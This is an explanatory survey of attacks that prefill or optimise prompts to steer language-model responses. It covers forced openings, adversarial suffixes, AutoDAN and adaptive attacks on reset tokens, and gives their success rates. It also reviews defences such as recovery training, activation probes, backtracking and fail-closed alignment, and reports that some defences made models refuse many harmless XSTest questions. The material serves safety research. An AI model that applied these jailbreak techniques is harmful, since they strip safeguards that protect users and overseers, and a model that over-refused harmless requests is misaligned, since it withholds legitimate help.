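Anthropic withdrew prefilling in Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog entry from the software vendor Agno, describes the same restriction for customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers as a current model, may still accept prefilling. Anthropic released it in October 2025, before the withdrawal, and the Opus 4.6 system card presents the lack of prefilling as a change from prior models, which would include Haiku 4.5.

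Even while Anthropic offered prefilling, customers could not use it to steer Claude's reasoning, because Anthropic did not support it together with extended thinking. According to Anthropic's migration guide, customers also cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2. They therefore cannot prefill at either of the positions that Struppek and colleagues tested on open models.

Customers can still supply whole earlier responses that the model never wrote, because their software sends the conversation so far with each API request. The Opus 4.6 system card calls this full-turn prefilling and treats it as less powerful than forcing the start of an unfinished response. Anthropic tested it by inserting harmful turns attributed to Claude, and found Opus 4.6 slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5.

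DeepSeek still documents prefilling as a beta feature, and Struppek and colleagues noted in February 2026 that several providers supported it.

Anthropic enforces its restriction in the API rather than in the model, so its own auditing software can still force the start of an unfinished response from Opus 4.6. Anthropic kept this ability because it helps draw out information about the model. The software that scores these audits has instructions not to count the resulting behaviour towards many of its measures, because outside users could not produce it.

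When a model's weights are open, users can run it without going through a provider. An autoregressive model receives the prompt and the response so far as one sequence of tokens, and it makes the same calculation whether it wrote the last twenty tokens or someone typed them in. A developer could release software that rejects prefilled responses, but anyone with the weights could run them with different software. Before release, however, the developer can change how the model continues from such an opening.

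## Can a model recover after its response has been pushed off course?

A forced opening no longer helps an attacker if the model stops following it. In the toy model, this would mean lowering the 0.6 probability of the attacker's phrase after opening A. Developers can do this with recovery training, in which a model learns from responses that start badly and then change course. They can also have software check a response while the model is writing it, or teach the model to retract text.

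### Training on responses that change course

Qi and colleagues built each recovery example from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They first chose a length k. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random whole number from 1 to 100. They then placed the first k tokens of the harmful answer after the request and trained the model to continue with the refusal, by minimising

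−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 sets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The switch from the harmful opening to the refusal is abrupt and can come in the middle of an instruction. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful opening. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, the researchers mixed in harmless requests paired with the original model's answers.

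| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed decoding settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Forced openings almost stopped working, but the suffix attack still succeeded on nearly one in five requests. When Fang and colleagues applied the same training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate with 10 forced tokens fell from 81.5% to 0.6%, and it was also 0.6% with 20 and 40. All of these openings were within the 100 tokens that the training covered.

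A few examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) forced the first six tokens of the response on nine open models. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded on 92.5% of requests to Vicuna-7B. The rate was 93.7% when the prompt included examples of plain refusals, but 15.0% when the examples began to comply and then refused. Showing the change of direction, and not just the refusal, seems to matter. The protection was weaker for Mistral-7B, where the rate fell only from 95.4% to 63.1%, and combining the forced opening with other jailbreaks restored much of the attack's success on Vicuna.

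### Refusing harmless requests

Xue and colleagues also found that their examples made most of the models refuse harmless requests, whatever their size. Qi and colleagues reported that recovery training made Llama 2's answers only slightly worse. On a test of general instructions, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time after the training, compared with 51.8% before.

That test contains few requests that sound dangerous. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) evaluated recovery-trained versions of five models on 50 harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that resemble harmful ones. They also measured the average success of six prompt attacks.

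| Model | Harmless XSTest requests answered, before → after | Average attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72% → 30% | 14.2% → 2.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% → 26% | 10.9% → 2.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | 98% → 40% | 40.9% → 2.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% → 100% | 47.5% → 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% → 98% | 28.5% → 9.0% |

Three of the models became much more likely to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, although all five still answered at least 95% of ordinary requests. Gemma2-9B kept answering everything but gained little protection. Qwen2.5-14B had the best balance on these two measures, yet training only lowered the suffix attack's success rate from 46% to 43%. Conversation quality, scored from 0 to 10, fell by 1.0 to 2.8 points on every model except Gemma2-9B. Recovery training can evidently reduce a model's usefulness much more than the result on Llama 2 suggested.

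### How long does the protection last?

An attacker who can force 20 tokens can usually force 500. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested in October 2025 whether models recover from long forced openings. The researchers took long harmful answers from a GPT model they had trained to misbehave, forced the first part of each answer on another model, and looked for typical refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. Ordinary models almost never refused once the forced text was long. Recovery-trained models did better, but after 500 forced tokens they refused only about 40% of the time. Even Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model that strongly resists short forced openings, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens.

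The researchers found that the models still represented the harm internally. Chat software marks the start of each turn with special tokens that show who is speaking. In training, refusals usually come right after the tokens that open the assistant's turn, so inserting those tokens in the middle of a response recreates the context in which the model learned when to refuse.

To see what the model computes at this point, the researchers collected harmful and harmless conversations and stopped the responses every 25 tokens. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish the two kinds using the model's internal activations. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on conversations it had not been trained on when it used the activations at an inserted assistant marker. It was consistently less accurate when it used those at the last token of the response. In Llama 3.1 8B,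 the last-token activations for harmful and harmless conversations became harder to tell apart as the response grew longer.

Two defences follow from this. The first, called rethinking, makes a temporary copy of the response at regular intervals, inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original response continues. The second defence runs the probe on the activations at the marker and stops the response if the probe classifies it as harmful.

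After 500 forced tokens, recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the dataset. Rethinking stopped 79% to 94% of requests on the ordinary model, and the probe stopped at least 99.7%. Across the open models, the probe still stopped nearly 100% of requests with up to 2,500 forced tokens, although it was trained on responses of at most 500 tokens. Rethinking also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% with 500 forced tokens.

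This comparison somewhat favours the probe. A recovery-trained model had to write a recognisable refusal within 50 tokens, so a later refusal counted as a failure. The probe only had to classify the text, and software then interrupted the response. On DeepSeek models, rethinking worked less well than the probe, so a model can represent harm clearly without refusing when given another chance. A model that is interrupted hasn't really recovered, but the attack still fails.

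The probe rarely interrupted harmless responses, with false alarms on 0.4% of XSTest requests for Gemma-2-9B and at most 1.8% on seven general benchmarks. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the response's length, so checking every 25 tokens would add about one second to a 1,000-token response. A separate safety model needs nearly half a second to check a 10,000-token response once, because it must reread all the text. The user may still see some harmful text before a check stops the response.

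### Refusal that doesn't depend on one signal

Coalson and Hong tried to make refusal more robust without training on forced openings. Earlier research had found that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in the activations, a pattern of internal values that is stronger for harmful requests. When Coalson and Hong removed one such direction from Llama3-8B, the model answered 92% of harmful requests. They call this failing open, because the model complies when it loses one safety mechanism.

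Their training, fail-closed alignment, forces the model to develop alternatives. In each of ten rounds, an algorithm finds a direction that controls refusal and adds it to a list. During training on harmful requests, the software removes every listed direction from the model's activations:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is the vector of activations, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions. The model has to learn to refuse using what remains in h′. A second part of the training keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

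Coalson and Hong then forced five models to begin with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable opening. The average attack success rate across models and lengths fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It was at most 5.5% for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but remained between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B alone accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 percentage points.

Llama3-8B was also the model that fail-closed alignment protected best against prompt attacks, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. So a model can resist almost every prompt attack in a test and still follow a forced opening. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need explicit training on forced openings. After fail-closed alignment, Llama3-8B still answered 92% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 26% after recovery training.

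### Taking text back

Recovery training leaves the harmful opening in the response and changes only what follows. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) instead trained models to discard that opening. When the model produces a special reset token, the software hides everything before the token from the user and shows only the new response, but the discarded text stays in the model's context.

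Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to follow a partial harmful answer with the reset token and a safe response. This alone had little effect, with Llama-3-8B resetting only 0.2% of its responses on the safety tests. Zhang and colleagues then added direct preference optimisation, using pairs that favoured resetting a harmful answer and penalised abandoning a safe one, which raised the share to 49.9%. When an attacker forced the opening of the response, the model reset 98.9% of the time, and the attack success rate was 2.6%, compared with 85.0% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the attack success rate fell from 50.4% to 11.6%.

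The models sometimes discarded harmless text too. On the safety tests, users waited about one second longer for the first words they could keep, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, so the average delay and slowdown would be much smaller.

Resetting wastes the good text in a long response that contains a single harmful passage. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back to any point and replacing only the harmful passage. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, simplified this by training the model to produce a token that specifies how many preceding tokens the software should delete. For training data, they inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew what the model should retract and how it should continue.

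They then used reinforcement learning, with another language model judging the responses. A safe response or a successful correction received a reward of 1, and an uncorrected violation received −1. Retracting harmless text received −0.5, and an unsafe or incoherent correction received −0.2.

Sel and colleagues tested their models with harmful text placed partway through a response that began harmlessly. The attack succeeded in 68% to 81% of test cases on ordinary versions of five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and in 3% to 7% on the versions trained to retract. After supervised training alone, the success rate was already 3% to 6%, so reinforcement learning made little difference. It helped more on plain harmful requests, where it lowered the rate from 14–17% to 1–2%. The inserted passages resembled those in the training data, so the results may overstate how well the protection generalizes.

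When Sel and colleagues blocked retraction only in the middle of responses, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 1% to 7%. The model therefore sometimes writes harmful passages in the middle of a response without an attacker placing them there, and it normally retracts them.

Retraction also limits exact control. A recovery-trained model can refuse to continue from an attacker's phrase, but the phrase stays in the response. If the model can retract text, the phrase can be deleted before anyone reads it, as long as the software holds back the latest tokens for long enough. The model has to recognise the phrase as harmful, though, so a harmless phrase would probably remain.

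Training took about 800 GPU hours per model and changed scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 0.3 percentage points. Those tests would not detect the false refusals that XSTest measures.

### Noticing someone else's words

The defences so far rely on detecting harm. A model could also resist inserted text if it could tell that the text was not its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models predict the next token with more certainty when they continue their own text. At around 70 billion parameters, the branching factor was 10% to 33% lower on a model's own answers than on other models' answers to the same prompts. Models with around 2 billion parameters showed essentially no difference.

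In another experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to choose a food and describe it, but forced the answer to begin with haggis. The rest of the answer was less predictable than when the prompt had asked for haggis. The same happened with seven other topics. The base model showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that chat training leads a model to choose a topic before it writes the first token. A forced opening that conflicts with that choice continues to affect the model's predictions.

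The model could sometimes report the interference when asked. On five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, it gave the answer "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. G. and Lindsey then replaced the model's stored activations for the prompt with those from a prompt that matched the forced topic. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The model therefore seems to compare the response with what it had planned to say based on the prompt. G. and Lindsey suggest building a defence on this signal, but the experiment does not show how often it would work.

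In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this question using harmless preferences, such as a choice between independent and blockbuster games, so that refusal training would not affect the results. They inserted text that argued against the model's usual choice, then asked the model whether it had written all the earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful wording of the question, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

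Detection and resistance were only loosely related. When the inserted text opened the answer, Opus 4.5 detected it but still followed it in 28% of cases, and returned to its usual choice without detecting it in 12%. A style mismatch mainly affected whether models detected inserted text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it. An attacker who imitates the model's style might avoid detection without gaining much more control over the answer.

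In a test of 14 models with altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned the changes unprompted. Detection in realistic settings was also less reliable than the preference test suggests. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted transcripts that showed it misbehaving, but there were no genuine ones for comparison. Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work on a set of programming tasks. In one case, hidden formatting tags added by the testing software revealed the insertions.

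### When the attacker knows about the defence

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack for their reset-trained models. It optimised a suffix to produce a harmful answer while keeping the reset token unlikely throughout. This succeeded on 21.0% of requests for Llama and 27.5% for Gemma, compared with 73.0% and 82.0% for models without resets. But AutoDAN, an existing attack that writes long, readable prompts, reached 37.0% and 60.0% without targeting the reset token, so the first attack's success rates understate what an attacker can do.

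The suffix and AutoDAN attacks also worked better than forcing the opening, even though forcing guarantees the opening words and a suffix only makes them likely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that an adversarial suffix puts the model in a state unlike any in its training, and that AutoDAN's prompts differ from the training data in a similar way. Sel and colleagues tried the same adaptive approach on their models, and the success rate stayed at 4.3% to 4.7%. They used different models and training data, so it is unclear why their result was better.

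Repeated attempts also weaken the protection that resets provide. Over ten ordinary attempts per request at a temperature of 1, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model with resets gave at least one unsafe response to 16% of requests, and their Gemma model did so for 39%. Without resets, the shares were 66% and over 80%.

These tests assume that the attacker can't write the reset token or lower its probability. Anyone running an open-weight model can do both, or show the text the software would have hidden. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges that its inserted markers have the same problem, because anyone who controls the software can remove the check.

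Recovery training changes the model's weights, so changing the software doesn't remove its effect, but further training can. With 100 forced tokens, the refusal rate of recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B fell from 90% to 10% after 50 training steps on harmless instructions. The probe still stopped more than 99% of such responses after 1,000 steps. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model on its machines could therefore keep the probe working, but someone who downloads the model can run it without the probe.

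## How much of a response can an optimised prompt dictate?

An attacker who controls only the prompt can search for one that makes the wanted text likely, but can't force any part of the response. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* how well such a search works for the start of a response. Their search needs an open model's weights, although some of the prompt suffixes it found also worked on hosted models.

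### Aiming at the opening

Let x be the request, a the adversarial suffix, and t₁, …, t_H the words the attacker wants at the start of the response. The search looks for the suffix that minimises

L(a) = −log P(t₁, …, t_H | x, a)

By the chain rule, this is a sum with one term per target token. The attacker knows the target in advance, so their software can calculate the sum without having the model generate any text.

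Zou and colleagues targeted a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. A complete harmful answer would have been a poor target, because it is only one of many possible answers and perhaps not a likely one. A single word of agreement would also have been risky, because the suffix might lead the model to agree to something else. They optimise only for the short phrase and let the model generate the rest of the response, which works because alignment is often shallow.

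Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, and the attack succeeded on 99% of the requests to Vicuna-7B and 56% to Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they tried several suffixes per request on hosted models, at least one succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2.

These rates measure control over meaning, but Zou and colleagues also tested control over exact wording. They drew 100 targets from a set of harmful strings that averaged 16 tokens, and used the search to choose a 20-token prompt for each. Vicuna reproduced 88% of the strings exactly and Llama 2 reproduced 57%, compared with 25% and 3% under the best earlier method. A prompt can therefore dictate a whole sentence, at least at the start of a response.

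### Why a later target is harder

Suppose the attacker wants a phrase s to begin right after position k. Let u stand for any run of k tokens that could come first. The probability of success is then

P(s after position k | x) = Σ P(u | x) × P(s | x, u)

where the sum runs over every possible u, and x now includes the suffix. The 0.33 in the toy model was a sum of this kind, with three earlier texts. When the target is the opening, k is zero and there is nothing to sum over. For a later target, the attacker can't check every earlier text, but might assume one of them and optimise the phrase against that.

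Doing so improves only one term. In the toy model, a suffix that made the phrase certain after opening A would raise the total to 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53. But the suffix also affects which opening the model chooses. If it lowered the probability of A to 0.3 and raised B to 0.4 and C to 0.3, the total would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, which would erase almost all of the gain.

In longer responses, any particular text before the attacker's phrase is usually much less probable. If the attacker assumes that a certain 20-token passage will come before the phrase, and the model gives each token of that passage a probability of 0.9, the whole passage appears in only 12% of responses. Perfect control after the passage would therefore guarantee the phrase in only 12% of responses. The attacker could make the passage part of the target, but would then have to dictate 20 extra tokens.

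Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. The model then writes the same earlier text every time it receives the same prompt, so only that text matters. But any change to the suffix can change the earlier text, and an improvement measured after the old text may not carry over to the new one.

This is easier when the phrase fits equally well after most earlier texts, because a suffix that improves one term may then improve many others.

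### How many tokens can an attacker dictate?

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured exact control over random tokens. Most of the experiments changed the model's activations at the start of the input, which gives an attacker far more freedom than choosing words. An attack succeeded if the model's most likely continuation matched the target at every token. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which half the attacks succeeded, and found that

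t_max = κa

where a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls. The constant κ was about 24 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 105 for one with 2.8 billion. Controlling the activations of a single token was therefore enough to dictate dozens of tokens.

To compare models, Fort converted the attacker's input and the dictated output to bits. In the 70M model, each token's activations consist of 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits. Choosing one token from a dictionary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so 24.2 dictated tokens amount to about 378 bits. The attacker therefore needs about 22 bits of input for each bit of output (8,192 / 378). Fort gives a range of roughly 16 to 25 for the Pythia models. For three models from other families, the attacker needed 27 to 49.

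An attacker with prompt-only access can choose tokens but can't set activations directly. Fort tested this kind of attack on the 70M model by replacing tokens at the start of a 40-token text. Dictating one random token took 11.7 replacements, two took 16.7 and four took 33.4, an average of about eight attack tokens per dictated token. Fort used a simple search, so a better search might need fewer replacements.

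### Distance or uncertainty?

In another experiment on the 70M model, Fort placed random text between the attacked activations and the target. Up to 100 tokens of random text did not weaken the attack. Longer text weakened it gradually, but with 2,000 tokens in between, one token's activations could still dictate about eight tokens.

The intervening text was fixed, and the attack could take it into account. The sum above therefore had only one possible earlier text, with a probability of 1. The experiment tested the effect of distance without uncertainty about the intervening text, and it suggests that a distance of 100 tokens is not much of an obstacle in itself. Fort's token attack also worked across fixed text when it changed the first 12 of 40 tokens, leaving 28 unchanged tokens before the target.

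In a real response, the model writes the intervening text itself, and that text can change with every new suffix. The attacker's uncertainty about that text is probably a larger obstacle than distance, but Fort did not test this. The distance experiment also used a very small model, random text and attacks on activations. A model might be harder to divert from continuing coherent text than from continuing random text.

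### Why likely phrases cost less

At eight attack tokens per dictated token, a 20-token suffix can dictate about 2.5 arbitrary tokens. Yet Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens to dictate sentences that averaged 16 tokens. They used larger models and a better search, and their targets were ordinary sentences, to which a model assigns a much higher probability than to random tokens.

A token with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to specify. For 2.5 arbitrary tokens, that is about 39 bits. The table assumes the attacker is limited to 39 bits and shows how many tokens they could specify if the model already gave each one a higher probability.

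| Probability of each token before the attack | Cost per token | Tokens covered by 39 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 15.6 bits | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 bits | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 bits | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 39 |

This is only a rough guide, because no experiment shows that an attacker's effort converts into bits at a constant rate. The search could also have put words from the target into the prompt for the model to repeat.

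An attacker may need even fewer prompt tokens to elicit text that the model has memorised. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, searched for the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a given text exactly. For many famous quotations, the prompt had fewer tokens than the quotation, but this was not the case for texts published after the model's training. In one case, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a particular 16-word quotation when given a plain request for a famous quote plus two optimised tokens.

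Schwarzschild and colleagues also mention that a request to count from 1 to 1,000 can make a model produce the entire sequence. The prompt dictates the middle of the response as well as the start because a simple rule determines every token, but the attacker can't choose the text freely.

The number of possible prompts limits how much arbitrary text an attacker can dictate, however well they search. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵐ prompts of m tokens, and each produces one response at temperature zero. Together, these prompts can place at most Vᵐ different phrases at any given position. There are Vᵐ⁺¹ phrases of m + 1 tokens, so at most one in V of them is reachable. This limit is the same at the start and in the middle of a response, so the middle is harder to control because the right prompt is harder to find.

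In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) proved a similar limit for soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that don't have to correspond to real tokens. The length of text that a soft prompt can dictate grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Beyond that length, the share of texts that a soft prompt can dictate falls exponentially. At other temperatures, a text outside that share can't appear with a probability above 50%.

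Meyer and colleagues optimised up to five vectors to make a model reproduce a text exactly. The success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. That length was greater for passages from books than for random strings. The simplest version of the theoretical limit was 8 to 20 times higher than the measured limit. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports forcing more than 150 random characters with one optimised vector and more than 400 with ten. An attacker who can only type a prompt can't use such vectors.

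### Reachable sets

In control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system, the reachable set is the set of outputs that some input can produce. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) estimated this set for three language models. For passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, they searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, made a chosen token the most likely to follow it.

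| Chosen next token | Share for which the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | At least 97% for each model |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% for each model |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% for Falcon-7B |

The last result is close to Fort's, although Falcon-7B is about 100 times larger than Fort's model. Fort found that 11.7 attack tokens gave a 50% chance of dictating one random token. In both experiments, the text between the attack and the target was fixed.

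Bhargava and colleagues found that a prompt of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among all the tokens they managed to make most likely, the initially unlikely ones didn't need noticeably longer prompts than the initially likely ones. This fits poorly with the idea that the required prompt length rises strictly with a token's improbability in bits, although they succeeded much more often with initially likely tokens.

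These results are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs of a single attention layer are unreachable with a given number of control tokens, but this doesn't establish which words a whole model can produce. They tested only single output tokens and left longer outputs to future work, so their experiments don't show whether a prompt can dictate a phrase or control what comes after text the model writes itself.

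In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied semantic control instead. They asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for text with a certain property, then gave feedback and let them try again over up to five turns. A model counted as fully controllable if it could reach every requested value from at least 90% of starting conversations.

When asked to write with a given level of formality, no model was fully controllable without examples. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Gemma3-4B covered 80% of the range when asked for strings of 1 to 10 characters, and 61% when asked for sentences with a given average word length. On the word-length task, SmolLM3-3B covered 18% and Qwen3-4B covered 7%. Gemma3-4B was also not fully controllable when asked simply for an odd or an even number, but Qwen3-4B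 was.

Cheng and colleagues provide a statistical guarantee. To find, with confidence 1 − δ, every one of N possible values that a prompt produces with probability at least p, it is enough to sample

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

prompts. With ten values and both δ and p at 0.05, that is 104 prompts. The guarantee applies only to the kind of prompts sampled, so an optimised prompt might reach values that these did not. Unlike the results of Bhargava and colleagues, the estimate of what is reachable from most conversations is not a lower bound, because it can include values that too few conversations reach. It also describes each response as a whole, so it says nothing about position.

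### Aiming at a meaning instead

Newer attacks often aim for a kind of response instead of a fixed opening. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) treats exact and semantic control as separate tasks, which it calls string elicitation and rubric-based elicitation.

The argument for aiming at a meaning is that a suffix can make the chosen opening very likely and still not produce a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) therefore replaces the fixed opening with the average score of the responses the model actually writes:

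maximise E[R(y)], where y ~ P(· | x, a)

R(y) is a judge's score for how harmful response y is. The average covers all earlier texts, weighted by probability, so the attacker doesn't have to assume a particular one.

In principle, the same objective could target an exact phrase in the middle of a response. If R(y) were 1 when the phrase appeared in the right place and 0 otherwise, its average would equal the sum over earlier texts. But the attacker has to estimate that average from samples. If the phrase appears in one response in a million, 1,000 samples will almost certainly all score zero, and the search will have nothing to improve on. Harmful responses can take many forms, so a search for them is much more likely to find some to start from.

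Other work suggests the same. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompts optimised for one response could also produce others with the same meaning but different wording. It concludes that targeting exact text restricts the search unnecessarily. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) repeatedly adjusts its target to stay close in meaning to the model's current response, because a prompt is more likely to be able to produce such a target.

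The choice of target also affects how the response reads. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes optimised for a fixed opening made models recite that opening word for word. Suffixes optimised for an objective based on entropy, the uncertainty of the model's predictions, usually produced more natural answers in the model's own style, but the attacker no longer controlled the first words.

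An attacker can also optimise a suffix to produce a particular internal state in the model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searches for suffixes that reproduce the activations associated with answering in German. Setting those activations directly made Gemma-2-2B answer in German on 90% of 30 test prompts, so a suffix that imitates them shouldn't be expected to do better. Suffixes longer than 20 tokens took more time to optimise and worked little better. This kind of attack can affect the middle of a response as much as the start, since the whole answer should be in German, but it doesn't let the attacker choose what the answer says.

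### Asking for a word in a set place

If the phrase is harmless, the attacker may not need a suffix and can simply ask the model for it. The better the model follows such instructions, the more precisely the attacker can control where the phrase appears.

Instructions about some positions in a response are easier for models to follow than others. IFEval, a widely used test of instructions that software can check, includes requests to begin a certain paragraph with a given word (*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, 2025). The model can recognise the start of a paragraph when it gets there. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval as a whole (Pyatkin, Malik et al., *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025).

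Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on IFEval's 25 types of instruction, so they created IFBench with 58 new ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The researchers then trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever software confirmed that they had followed an instruction. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on instructions about words and from 13.3% to 36.7% on instructions about sentences. The training also lowered its score on AlpacaEval, which tests general answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Neither category of instruction tests position separately, so these scores don't show how often a model can put a given word in a given place.

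*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) tests this more directly by requiring a given word to be the third-to-last in a sentence. A model writing from left to right has to predict where the sentence will end before it gets there. The paper describes such constraints as difficult for many autoregressive models, and an ordinary masked diffusion model violated them 97.5% of the time.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from counting. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) asked models for texts of an exact length, up to 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 got the length exactly right in 1.9% of cases with a plain instruction, and in 94.2% when the prompt told it to write countdown markers as it went. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 0.6% to 72.1%. Marking its position in the text evidently makes a model much better at controlling length, and might also help it place a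 word at a chosen point. The markers would be visible in the response unless software removed them.

Some newer models still miscount in very short answers. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gives examples in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote four words instead of five and seven instead of eight. GPT-5.5 answered one question in exactly five words when the instruction stated the number directly, but in one word when the instruction expressed the same requirement as an exclusion. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often such models miscount. A model that reasons before it answers could draft the text and count the words first, which would give an attacker more precise control over position than these examples suggest.

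## Can an autoregressive model be made to write towards a fixed later passage?

An attacker who can't bring about a phrase through the prompt might fix it in the middle of a response and have the model write the text leading up to it. Programmers want something similar when they ask a model to complete code above lines they have already written. Suppose a short Python function lacks its third line:

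```
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    [missing line]
    return total / count
```

Let p be the text before the gap, s the text after it and m a possible middle. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a middle given both sides is

P(m | p, s) = P(m | p) × P(s | p, m) / Σ P(m′ | p) × P(s | p, m′)

where the sum runs over every possible middle m′. The first factor is the probability that the model writes this middle after p, and the second is the probability that it then continues with s. The table works through the example with invented figures.

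| Missing line | Probability after the first two lines | Probability that the last line follows | Product | Probability given both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count = len(numbers)` | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0600 | 0.96 |
| `return total / len(numbers)` | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.03 |

A model that sees only the first two lines will usually return the result straight away, which leaves the last line with no purpose. Taking the last line into account makes the definition of `count` almost certain.

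A model can easily calculate both factors for any one middle, but summing over every possible middle is difficult. The sum here has only three terms because the table groups most middles together. For a gap of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have about 10⁹⁴ terms, and a computer that checked a billion middles per second would need about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years.

### Why there is no general shortcut

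There is a shortcut for simpler models in which each token depends only on the one before it. A program can work backwards from the fixed passage, calculating the chance of reaching it from every token at every position. For the 20-token gap, this would take about 20 × 50,000², or 5 × 10¹⁰, multiplications. Pachet and Roy (2026) explain in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that the method fails for autoregressive models in general, because each prediction can depend on all the earlier text.

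The proof uses an artificial model that writes a random string of ones and zeros, which stand for the true and false values of the variables in a logic formula. If the values make the formula true, the text ends there. Otherwise the model writes one more token before ending. For the formula "A or B", three of the four combinations make it true, so the text ends after the two values with probability 3/4. For a formula with 100 variables, multiplying this probability by 2¹⁰⁰ gives the number of solutions. Counting solutions is #P-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of other counting problems, and nobody knows of one. Even the probability that a text ends at a chosen position can therefore be very hard to calculate. A fixed opening needs no such calculation, because the model continues from it.

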